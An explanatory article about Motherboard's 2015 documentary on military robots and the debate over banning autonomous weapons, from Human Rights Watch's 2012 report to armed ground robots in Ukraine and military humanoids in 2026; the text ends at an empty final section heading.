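# Inhuman Kind (The Dawn of Killer Robots), Motherboard's 2015 documentary on autonomous weapons

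## What is Inhuman Kind, and what was being debated when it came out?

*Inhuman Kind* is a 2015 documentary about military robots and about weapons that might one day choose their own targets. Motherboard, VICE Media's technology site and video channel, made the film and released it on 16 April 2015. Diplomats were meeting in Geneva that week to discuss such weapons, and a coalition of campaign groups was pressing them to agree on a ban.

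### The film

The film had two titles from the start. Motherboard released a trailer for *Inhuman Kind* that promised the full film the following week, then posted it as *The Dawn of Killer Robots*, with a synopsis that kept the first title. The release date comes from TheTVDB, a user-edited television database, whose entry, *The Dawn of Killer Robots* (2025), rounds the running time to 29 minutes. VICE lists it as 28 minutes and 39 seconds. The byline names Connelly LaMar and Brian Anderson but doesn't specify their roles. The credits at the Webby Awards, an internet prize, list only VICE Media as the entrant and Motherboard as the team.

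According to Motherboard's synopsis, the film follows a small group of US Army bomb disposal robots and a pair of six-foot humanoid robots from DARPA, the agency that funds research for the US Department of Defense. The bomb disposal robots are remote-controlled vehicles of a type that the military has also fitted with weapons. The film also includes interviews with Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for her work against landmines, the physicist Max Tegmark and others, and it draws a comparison with the invention of nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's article from the time, *Today's Incredible Robots Are the Killing Machines of the Future*, adds that the humanoid is Atlas, which Boston Dynamics built, and that the crew also interviewed researchers at Virginia Tech who were writing software for it. Laughing Squid, a culture blog, noted that the film includes the views of both supporters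 and opponents of the military's robot programmes.

A week later, on 23 April, Motherboard posted an eight-minute companion video about Brian Castner, a former US military bomb technician. Castner served three tours in the Middle East and led a bomb disposal unit on two of them, according to TheTVDB's *Meet the Robotic Bomb Squad* (2025). In 2006, around Kirkuk in Iraq, he and his crew used small remote-controlled robots to deal with car bombs and improvised explosives. They relied on the robots so much that they came to see them as teammates, and Motherboard went to ask Castner whether he still felt attached to them years later. The main film presents this sort of robot as something the military can arm, whereas Castner had used it to keep technicians well away from bombs.

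### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Neither the bomb disposal robots nor Atlas was an autonomous weapon, and a viewer who misses this will misunderstand most of the argument. As a hypothetical example, three machines could each destroy a truck driving towards a checkpoint.

The first is a drone. Its pilot may be thousands of miles away, but watches the truck through a camera, decides that it is hostile and fires. The second is a gun on wheels. Robotics companies showed the US military a machine like this at Fort Benning in October 2013. According to VICE, thermal imaging helped to find the enemy, and an operator in a safe place pressed a button to fire the machine gun, so a person still decided when to shoot. Someone switches on the third machine and sends it to the area. It fires when its software matches what the sensors pick up to a target description that programmers wrote beforehand,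 without anyone looking at this particular truck and deciding to attack it.

Only the third machine is an autonomous weapon, because a program rather than a person picks its target. Distance doesn't affect the classification, nor does the absence of a crew, since all three are unmanned. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted that month: an autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator."

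Weapons that fire by themselves while a person watches and can stop them are hard to classify. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into three classes. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only on a human command, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself but a supervisor can override it, and "out of the loop" if it needs no human input. The report uses "fully autonomous" only for the last class and for supervised weapons whose supervision is too limited to matter. The longer version of the Pentagon's definition, which the philosopher Michael Robillard quotes in *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us*, also counts weapons with a human override as autonomous.

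A robotic sentry from the South Korean company Samsung Techwin shows the difference. In *Killer Robots*, a November 2012 Democracy Now! interview, Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, said the sentry was not yet fully autonomous because a human could still override its decision, though he doubted anyone would. If such a machine fires unless somebody stops it, the Pentagon's wording already covers it.

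In the same interview, Williams said that people who hear "killer robots" automatically think of drones, which she called a precursor. Much of the public discussion, including Motherboard's, switches between drones and killer robots.

### From a report to a campaign

Until 2012, the debate over autonomous weapons was mostly confined to a small circle of soldiers, lawyers, roboticists and philosophers. On 19 November of that year, Human Rights Watch (2012) took it to a wider public by calling on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had fielded one. It made the case in *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report accepted that the weapons did not yet exist, but cited predictions that militaries could have them within 20 to 30 years. It also pointed to defensive systems, already in use in many countries, that respond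 automatically to incoming munitions.

Human Rights Watch based its legal argument on the rules that protect civilians in war. Attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Human Rights Watch held that applying these rules takes human judgment. A soldier has to judge whether a person running towards him is frightened or attacking, and it thought no robot could read that person's intentions. It also objected that machines have no compassion to restrain them, that leaders who risk none of their own troops may go to war more readily, and that it is hard to say who should answer for an unlawful killing by a machine. The commander, the programmer and the manufacturer are each some way removed from the act, and punishing a robot makes no sense.

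Critics attacked the claim about judgment. Tom Standage, then digital editor of *The Economist*, said in a clip played by Democracy Now! that programmers could build robot soldiers not to commit war crimes, and that robots would feel no anger or excitement in combat. Benjamin Wittes (2012), who writes on law and national security, made the objection in the title of his reply, *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans to Discriminating and Proportionate Robots?* The objection has force because part of the case for a ban was a forecast about what software would never be able to do, and if the forecast failed, a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. The worries about accountability and about easier wars would remain, because they apply even to accurate machines.

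Two days after the report, on 21 November 2012, the Pentagon issued a policy of its own, Directive 3000.09. It was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The central requirement in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Three kinds of system could then go through the ordinary approval process:

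- semi-autonomous weapons, which on an unmanned platform must not pick new targets for themselves if they lose contact with the operator;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend manned bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attack, so long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as electronic jamming.

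Three of the department's most senior officials had to approve anything beyond these, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive those conditions, except for the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

People who wanted a ban disagreed about what the directive meant. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* describes it as requiring a human to always be "in-the-loop" when lethal force is at issue, unless high-level officials waive the rule. Mark Gubrud (2012) read it in nearly the opposite way in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published on the site of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other specialists. He thought that at first glance it looked like a flat rejection of a ban, with a presumption that the United States would go on to build and use the weapons.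 He relied on a clause instructing commanders to use autonomous weapons in accordance with the directive, which can just as well be read as a limit on how they use them. But the wording favours Gubrud on the main point. The second category above is "on the loop" by Human Rights Watch's definition, and the directive sets up an approval process for lethal weapons outside the three categories rather than prohibiting them.

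The coalition Williams speaks for in the film was forming at the same time. Nine civil society organisations met in New York in October 2012 and agreed to create the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as she recounted later in 2015 in VICE's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*. Human Rights Watch coordinated it, and the robot arms control committee was another founder. Williams told Democracy Now! that the founders had the landmine campaign in mind as a model, with its steering committee, national and international strategies, and governments willing to act as partners. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013.

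### What Motherboard had already reported

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, raised many objections to the technology in a report to the Human Rights Council and called for national moratoria. Motherboard took up the subject on 10 June (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2013), when it published an interview by Greg Thomas with Peter Asaro, a scholar at The New School in New York who had co-founded the robot arms control committee in 2009. Thomas wrote that Heyns had drawn heavily on Asaro's research. In the extract that survives in Robohub's *Meet the man behind the push to ban killer robots* (2013), Asaro worries that building machines better than humans brings a new kind of danger that people are not ready to handle.

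Brian Merchant's article for Motherboard that October was gloomier. He wrote it the day after activists and scholars presented their case to representatives of 13 countries at the United Nations in New York. He credited them with packed meetings and a statement for a ban signed by 272 scientists and technologists in 37 countries. But he also pointed to the gun robot at Fort Benning and a new Amnesty International report, which by his account found that American drone strikes had killed up to 900 civilians. He concluded that the Campaign was "not going well" when judged by "hard numbers".

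Merchant's numbers were deaths from drones, which the Campaign had not set out to stop. He acknowledged this more than once, but argued that the line between drones and autonomous weapons was getting thinner. Drone deaths are still an odd measure of the Campaign's progress. The Campaign would have chosen to measure whether governments were willing to negotiate, and by that measure it was doing rather well. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 states agreed the next month to hold an expert meeting on "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

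### Geneva, April 2015

Those states were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. It appealed to campaigners because its members had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army used them in battle. But the members decide by consensus, so a few reluctant states can hold up the rest.

The first expert meeting took place in Geneva in May 2014, and the second opened on 13 April 2015. Both were informal, with no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Williams wrote *Killer robots are not "inevitable"* (2015) from the second meeting on 15 April, the day before the film came out. She reported that states had repeatedly spoken of the need for "meaningful human control" over weapons that kill people, and that some wanted to go beyond informal talks or supported a prohibition outright. Others, including nuclear-armed states that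 led in developing the technology, thought it was too early to do much more than keep talking, which she called a diversionary tactic.

Williams is a partisan witness, so her sense that the ban's supporters were gaining ground deserves some caution. Very few governments had endorsed a ban. Pakistan was the first, in May 2013, four more followed during the 2014 meeting, and Ghana joined them on 16 April 2015, the day Motherboard released the film. Britain came out against a ban in the week of the second meeting. Delegates could agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on how much control was enough, and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" left the same question open.

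## Who speaks in the film, and what do they argue?

When Motherboard announced *Inhuman Kind*, it named only two speakers, Jody Williams and Max Tegmark. Gizmodo adds the Virginia Tech researchers who were programming Atlas, but doesn't name them.

Williams campaigned against landmines before she turned to autonomous weapons. She built the International Campaign to Ban Landmines from two member organisations, with herself as the only staff member, as she recalled in Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, an interview she gave at The Hague later that April. Her campaigners laid a simulated minefield that diplomats had to cross to reach the negotiating room, and hung up a clock that counted victims as the talks dragged on. Governments agreed a treaty in 1997, the year she won the Nobel Peace Prize. The campaign against killer robots couldn't use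 much of this approach, because the weapon had no victims to count. For its launch in London, it took a "friendly killer robot" to Parliament.

Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence.

The Virginia Tech researchers are harder to identify. The university contributed to two teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, according to Virginia Tech's *2 College of Engineering robotics teams prep for DARPA Robotics Challenge finale* (2015). A local company, TORC Robotics, and a German university led Team ViGIR, with help from Virginia Tech's computer scientists. One of the university's engineering labs led the other team, VALOR. ViGIR used an Atlas, whereas VALOR entered its own humanoid, ESCHER, so the programmers in the film probably belonged to ViGIR.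 Both teams competed for a $2 million first prize for a robot that could assist rescue workers in a disaster. Gizmodo's reviewer believed in the researchers' good intentions but not in the programme's. The civilian and military work did overlap, since ESCHER's software drew on a shipboard firefighting robot that the Office of Naval Research had sponsored, according to a Navy photo caption by John Williams (2015).

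Laughing Squid mentions supporters of the military's robot programmes, but no published description of the film identifies them. They may be the engineers and soldiers who worked with the machines. Gizmodo describes only two groups of interviewees, the teams building humanoids for the government and the critics. Someone can support a rescue robot without wanting a machine to choose whom to kill, so perhaps nobody in the film defends autonomous weapons. The people who opposed a ban in 2015 made their case elsewhere.

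### Williams's argument

The reviews quote one remark Williams makes in the film, that the United States wants to weaponise whatever its military develops. The best sources for the rest of her argument are her Geneva article, the interview at The Hague, and an essay she wrote for Motherboard later that year.

In the Geneva article, Williams wrote that human beings must not cede "the power of life and death" to machines they have designed. She thought people could see this without technical expertise, just as she could see why governments should ban nuclear weapons without being a nuclear physicist. The objection would apply even to a machine that never hit a civilian, because nobody would have decided that the particular person it killed should die.

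Williams asserted this principle more than she argued for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, the guest in Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, offered a reason for it in a 2016 article: soldiers owe even their enemies a minimum of respect, and handing the killing to a machine denies them that respect. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, published in the summer of 2015, gives a simpler version, that killing ought to be a hard decision that takes an emotional toll on whoever makes it. Neither reason will persuade someone who thinks that people in a war zone mainly care whether they survive.

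The principle is also difficult to turn into instructions for a weapons designer. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, explained why in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). Suppose a soldier sees an enemy tank and launches a missile that uses radar to home in on it. The soldier has still chosen the target if the missile can search only a kilometre or so for a minute, but not if it can search 1,000 kilometres for eight hours. Scharre compared the first case to a police dog sent after a suspect and the second to a mad dog roaming the streets. He saw no obvious place to draw the line between them, and the right limit for tanks in a city would be wrong for ships on the high seas.

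Williams shared Human Rights Watch's worry about who would answer for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. At The Hague she described a drone that takes off, decides by itself that a whole room is a target and blows it up, and she asked who was accountable. When the interviewer then asked who would control a swarm of such drones, Williams said the commander who decided to release them would. That answers her own question fairly well, because armies already hold commanders responsible for shells and missiles that nobody can steer after launch.

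Heather Roff, a political scientist at the University of Denver, told Popular Science that with autonomous weapons, "suddenly everything becomes an accident," because a war crime requires intention. The magazine gave the example of a swarm that attacks only other drones. The swarm finds enemy drones in a crowd of civilians and destroys itself among them, too quickly for anyone to approve a thousand targets. The commander meant to hit drones, so the authorities express regret and perhaps blame the enemy for flying there. Lawmakers could respond by punishing recklessness as well as intent, but a prosecutor would then have to show that the commander knew how the software was likely to behave, and the commander may not have understood it well enough.

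Much of the Geneva article is about the word "inevitable". Williams thought that people repeated it to make opposition seem pointless, and she called it disempowering. In the essay for VICE she wrote that killer robots would become inevitable only if the people who thought them wrong did nothing. Her account of the word's effect on an audience is plausible, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false. To argue against the prediction itself, she relied on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

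Scharre compiled a list of attempts to control weapons going back to ancient India. It includes enough successes and failures to support either side, so a single precedent is weak evidence. The bans on landmines, cluster munitions and biological weapons have largely worked, while attempts to restrict submarine warfare and bombing from the air failed. He thinks a ban works better when everyone can agree on what it forbids. That weakens Williams's case, since states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was.

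One of the film's main interviewees rejected the claim that killer robots are inevitable, but others kept using the word. Popular Science applied it to the ban instead of the weapons. In 2020, Vice used a nearly identical synopsis for *The Killer Robot Takeover is Inevitable*, which is presumably a repost of *Inhuman Kind*.

In the essay, Williams did call it inevitable that armies fielding autonomous weapons would create a military need that didn't exist before. She argued that no army could say it needed such weapons in 2015, because none had them, and that the real motives were military dominance and the billions of dollars contractors stood to earn. Once one army had them, others would want them too, and an arms race would follow. She expected the police to be next. North Dakota had recently allowed its police to put tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets on drones, although arming a drone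 doesn't make it autonomous.

Her premise that nobody had fielded such a weapon was too broad. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects, already fitted the usual definition. Scharre treats it as a rare exception, and in 2018 he knew of no case in which it had attacked on its own in combat. The premise is more defensible for weapons that hunt people. A more serious problem with the argument is that the military need for these weapons may arise before they exist. A government that only suspects a rival of building them has much the same reason to build its own as one that has seen them. Scharre similarly argued that countries keep armies because they don't trust each other, so even those that sign a ban will worry that others are cheating.

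### Tegmark and the atomic bomb

Neither Motherboard's synopsis nor the reviews quote Tegmark, but he described his general worry about artificial intelligence to Scientific American. People "screwed up a bunch of times" with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher, he said, but with human-level artificial intelligence "we want to get things right the first time." The fear is that a sufficiently intelligent program could keep improving its own software until it was far more intelligent than its makers, who would have no chance to correct an early mistake.

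Williams had a different worry, that a weapon can kill the wrong person without being intelligent. Scharre had heard heated disagreements at the United Nations between people who were picturing different machines. Some pictured a Terminator, and others "a Roomba with a gun on it", meaning a robot vacuum cleaner. He thought both were probably bad ideas, but for very different reasons. Motherboard treated the two worries as one when it promised a story about what artificial intelligence means for "the future of war and the human race". This weakens the film's premise, because a viewer who finds superintelligence far-fetched may also dismiss the danger from the weapons.

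The case for a ban doesn't depend on superintelligence. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, had told Popular Science's reporter that apocalyptic talk was harming their field, but both signed the open letter against autonomous weapons that Tegmark's institute published in July 2015.

The synopsis also mentions "a technological precedent forged in the atomic age". Williams made the same comparison in her essay, writing that nuclear weapons had transformed warfare 70 years earlier and that killer robots would do so again. Part of the comparison holds up well. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, warned the US government in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly for long. The government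 dropped the bomb two months later, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

The researchers who spoke out in 2015 were in a similar position, but had the advantage of speaking publicly. The Franck Report was secret, and most people did not learn that the atomic bomb existed until after Hiroshima. Popular Science asked whether the world would at least have considered a ban if it had known earlier. The magazine conceded that Hiroshima and Nagasaki might have suffered anyway from conventional firebombing.

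The comparison with nuclear weapons is much less helpful on how to stop an arms race. An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to produce enough for a few weapons. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated that a good team of doctoral students and postdocs could, within a few months, build a quadcopter that flew into a building, recognised a particular face and handed that person a rose. A miniature, mass-produced and armed version would take more work, but he guessed that a wartime crash programme could finish it in less than two years. The software would then cost almost nothing to copy, while anyone who copied the design of an atomic bomb would still need the uranium or plutonium.

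Verification is also harder than it is for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, and instruments can detect a nuclear test from another continent. But a remote-controlled drone may look exactly like an autonomous one, and its owner may be able to convert it with new software. Scharre described an attack in Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting over, in which a Harop, the successor to the Harpy, hit what appeared to be a bus full of fighters. He concluded that a person had probably directed it, because as far as anyone knew the Harop couldn't pick out a bus by itself. The manufacturer gave him few details when he asked. If a specialist couldn't be certain how the weapon had worked even after an attack, a treaty inspector would have little chance of working it out by looking at one in a hangar.

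The low price of autonomous weapons therefore supports arguments both for and against a ban. The July letter predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", which anyone could buy and use. That gives governments more reason to want a ban than if the weapons were expensive, but also makes a ban less likely to stop everyone from using them.

### The case against a ban

The people who made military robots had a simple defence of them. "When a robot gets blown up, that's another life saved," said Mark Belanger of the robot maker iRobot in WNYC's *Killer Robots + Ancient Rules of War = Trouble* (2014). This is a good defence of bomb disposal robots like the ones in the film, but not of autonomous weapons, because a remote-controlled robot keeps the soldier just as far from the explosion. To justify autonomy, someone has to explain why software should decide to fire.

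Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had been trying for years to make robots follow the laws of war. With funding from the US Army, he designed what he called an ethical governor, a program that would check each proposed attack against those laws and the robot's orders, and block any that violated either. Like Tom Standage of *The Economist*, he argued that robots lack the feelings that lead soldiers to kill civilians. He added that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, even if waiting gets it destroyed. Arkin thought robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

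In August 2015, Arkin called a ban premature in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He preferred a moratorium while researchers found out whether robots could reduce civilian deaths, and he was willing to accept a ban if they couldn't. His position directly challenges that of a Popular Science writer who had once thought the campaign a waste of time but now held that there was "no harm in banning autonomous weapons." If Arkin was right, a ban could lead to civilian deaths that better robots would have prevented.

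However, the governor might apply the law perfectly and still approve an attack on a farmer because the sensors had misclassified him as a fighter. Scharre pointed out that a machine can identify a radar signal more reliably than it can identify a combatant, since fighters in many modern wars don't wear uniforms. Arkin's and Human Rights Watch's claims were both forecasts, and in 2015 nobody had built a robot that could make these judgments in a real war.

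Evan Ackerman, a journalist who covers robots for IEEE Spectrum, doubted that a ban would work. He wrote in response to the July letter that the technology was too cheap and widely available for any treaty to keep people from building armed robots. He thought it would be more useful to make the robots behave ethically, and argued that the important question was whether they could do better than human soldiers and cause fewer casualties on both sides.

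Russell, Tegmark and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, replied in the same magazine within days. They pointed to earlier treaties, such as the one on chemical weapons, as evidence that bans can work. They also thought Ackerman should have asked where an arms race in such weapons would end, rather than how one robot would do against one soldier. And they found his two claims hard to reconcile, because he doubted that trained soldiers from law-abiding countries could follow the rules of war as well as a robot, yet his argument only worked if dictators and terrorists would use their robots according to those rules.

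The last point is the best in the exchange. An ethical governor protects civilians only if the weapon's owner installs it and leaves it switched on, and Ackerman himself expected the weapons to spread to people who wouldn't. The point applies less to Arkin, because he wanted a moratorium first and was prepared to give up on the weapons if the research failed. The three researchers were weaker on verification. A state that makes chemical weapons needs particular chemicals and plants, which inspectors can monitor, but a factory that makes armed autonomous drones may look much like one that makes ordinary drones. Their best answer is that an imperfect ban can still be worthwhile. Scharre's history supports them, because he counted the chemical weapons ban among those that have greatly reduced a weapon's use, even though Bashar al-Assad broke it in Syria.

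Both sides have since updated their arguments. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, published in April 2025, Human Rights Watch extended its objections from war to policing and border control, and argued that a machine which reduces people to data can't respect their dignity. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American arms company Anduril, gave the opposing view on CBS's *60 Minutes* the following month. He saw no moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour, and said the real choice was between smart weapons and dumb ones. His argument is stronger against a government that still lays mines than against Williams, who wanted to ban both landmines and autonomous weapons.

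## Did the robots in the film become weapons?

In the film, Williams says there is "nothing the US develops in the military sphere" that it doesn't want to weaponise. Gizmodo's reviewer agreed, and wrote that the only open question about Atlas was what kind of weapon it would become. Williams's claim is about what the military wants, and one experiment with a gun is enough to show that somebody wanted an armed robot. Showing that the robots became weapons also requires evidence of how many were armed and how soldiers used them.

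### From the Talon to SWORDS

In Iraq the US military relied mainly on two bomb disposal robots, iRobot's PackBot and Foster-Miller's Talon. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, describes how a soldier in a bomb squad, at a safe distance, drives the tracked robot up to a suspected bomb, examines the bomb through a zoom camera and takes it apart with a gripper on the end of the robot's arm. The Talon weighs a little over a hundred pounds and moves at about a jogger's pace.

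Foster-Miller made an armed version of the Talon, called SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System), by replacing the robot's arm with a gun mount. The mount could hold a machine gun, a grenade launcher or a rocket launcher. An operator watched through five cameras and controlled the robot by radio or fibre-optic cable.

The Army announced in December 2004 that SWORDS would go to Iraq early the next year, but the robots arrived about three years late. The Army sent only three, at $230,000 each, according to a 2008 article in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons. It never let them fire a shot there and cut the programme's funding soon after they arrived. Singer lists sniping among the robot's uses, which is hard to reconcile with this unless he meant planned uses.

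Nobody gave a full explanation for the withdrawal. Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground forces programmes, told a robotics conference in April 2008 that a gun had once started moving when it shouldn't have. Headlines about robots turning on American soldiers followed. Foster-Miller dismissed the story as an urban legend and admitted only to three minor faults during tests in the United States, one of them a loose wire. But the programme's managers had already told a *Wired* reporter that the robot sometimes took up to eight seconds to respond to a command. Fahey said the Army was cautious because after a really bad accident "it can take 10 or 20 years to try it again."

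The Army hadn't given up on the idea. A larger armed robot from the same company, MAARS, went to Iraq for testing that June. So Williams was right that the military wanted to arm this kind of machine. In the 1980s, however, Singer writes that officials kept weapons off unmanned vehicles for almost a decade because they wrongly believed Congress objected to arming them.

Talons were used far more for bomb disposal. The US had about 12,000 ground robots of all types in Iraq by the end of 2008. Bob Quinn, who ran the Talon business, said in Macmillan's *The Hurt Blocker* (2010) that some 3,000 Talons had been sent to Iraq at $100,000 each, and that Talons had carried out 112,000 missions to investigate and disarm bombs. These are a manufacturer's numbers, but even if they are far too high, three armed robots that never fired are a very small part of the Talon's history.

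### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, the year after the film came out, police in Dallas, Texas, used a bomb disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a man suspected of shooting more than a dozen people. The robot was remote-controlled, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' description of the attack, which is reproduced in James Madison University's *Explosives Used on US Police Robot to Kill* (2016).

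SWORDS had taken years to develop, but the Dallas police needed only an explosive, because a bomb disposal robot can also carry a bomb to a person. Whether such a robot is a weapon therefore depends largely on its user. Williams had expected the police to adopt military technology, and the Dallas police went further than the Army did with SWORDS. But people chose the target and decided to kill him, so the robot was not an autonomous weapon.

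### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has shown that armed ground robots are useful in war, which SWORDS never did. Its Defence Ministry counted 25,143 ground robot missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. On most of these missions, the robots took supplies to the front or brought wounded soldiers back. Soldiers had also carried out dozens of assaults using robots with remotely operated turrets, a tiny share of the more than 111,000 missions since January.

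That share probably understates the fighting, because armed robots can also guard a position. Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* that Ukraine's use of ground robots to hold and retake positions had accelerated over the previous six months. He describes an attack north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, on five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and taken cover in small buildings. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns. No Ukrainian infantry took part, but human operators controlled all five machines.

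A much larger attack near Lyman, reported in early November, failed. Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, according to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Some carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others carried explosives to detonate when they reached the enemy. No soldiers went with them, and Russian drones defeated them, Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe expected the defeat to matter little because Ukraine was building tens of thousands of ground robots.

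Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, is more doubtful about what such robots could do alone. In RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, he says they would probably struggle to hold territory, and compares them to tanks without infantry. He also says they regularly save soldiers' lives by moving casualties, delivering supplies and clearing mines. Russia uses ground robots too, though Ukraine's figures for them are inconsistent. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also cites a General Staff tally of only 3,213 since 2022.

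Most of these machines are Ukrainian, so they can't confirm a claim about what the United States wants. But the Pentagon committed more than $115 million to ground robot programmes in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, while Ukraine ordered over 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of the year.

### What happened to Atlas

DARPA launched its Robotics Challenge to speed up work on robots that could help after disasters like the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. WPI, a Massachusetts university that entered its own Atlas, explained that such robots would have to use tools made for people, drive unmodified vehicles, and cross rubble. The human shape was practical because stairs, doors and steering wheels fit human bodies.

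Atlas has so far not become a weapon, although Gizmodo told readers that they were watching "the baby steps of a future killer". The "pair" of humanoids in Motherboard's synopsis may be Team ViGIR's Atlas and Virginia Tech's ESCHER, but Gizmodo mentions only Atlas. The Virginia Tech researchers told Motherboard that they wanted to save lives after disasters, and nothing that has happened to Atlas since gives reason to doubt them. Boston Dynamics replaced the hydraulic Atlas with an electric one in 2024. In January 2026 it presented a production model for industrial work, intended for workplaces that include the car plants of its owner, Hyundai.

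In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including the Chinese company Unitree, signed an open letter promising not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and not to help anyone else do so. But in the full text, published by ANYbotics as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the companies said they would check what customers intended to do with the robots only "when possible", and they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing. They also had a commercial motive, because they worried that armed robots would make the public distrust unarmed ones too.

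A pledge like this restrains only the companies that make it. Michigan Tech's *leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) records that within two months of the pledge, a Chinese company had mounted a machine gun on a robot dog that a drone could drop into place. The pledge is good evidence of Boston Dynamics' intentions, but Williams was talking about the government's intentions, and the government can buy humanoids from other companies.

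### Humanoids for sale to armies

One of the companies it can buy from is Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up backed by Eric Trump, a son of the US president. Its humanoid, the Phantom MK-1, is about 5 feet 9 inches tall. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told the *Wall Street Journal* that an army could send humanoids into a building to reach a target instead of bombing the building (Tangermann, 2026, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*). DARPA had also wanted humanoids because they could go where people go.

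Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* says they mainly did supply work in dangerous areas, while eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* says they were limited to reconnaissance. Neither article reports that they fired a weapon. Each robot costs about $150,000, carries only 20 kilograms, isn't waterproof and has too little battery life for wide use. For now, soldiers have little reason to choose one over a cheaper wheeled machine.

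The company also has $24 million in US military research contracts. They cover inspection, logistics and handling weapons, but not lethal uses, as Dellinger (2026) points out in *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem*. But Pathak has said he expects to test armed Phantoms in Ukraine as early as 2027. This is the best evidence for Williams's claim as it applies to humanoids, since the Pentagon is funding a robot whose maker openly wants to arm it. However, the plan to arm it is the company's, and the Pentagon may not share it.

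Foundation's larger promises deserve scepticism. In November 2026 its co-founder Mike LeBlanc told the *Financial Times* that it was in talks about supplying Israel's military with up to 1,000 Phantoms, to patrol tunnels under Gaza and perhaps to fight. *Eric Trump's Humanoid Robots To Be Used In Gaza Genocide* (Johnstone, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, quotes the interview. Two months earlier, Pathak had said that the company had rolled out only about ten robots. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company failed to pay its staff on 30 October, after Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from it.

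Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that he aimed to have a humanoid robot in combat within six months (YAC News, *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots*, 2026). Amir expected simpler wheeled machines to keep their cost advantage over humanoids (*Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, 2026).

### Who chooses the target

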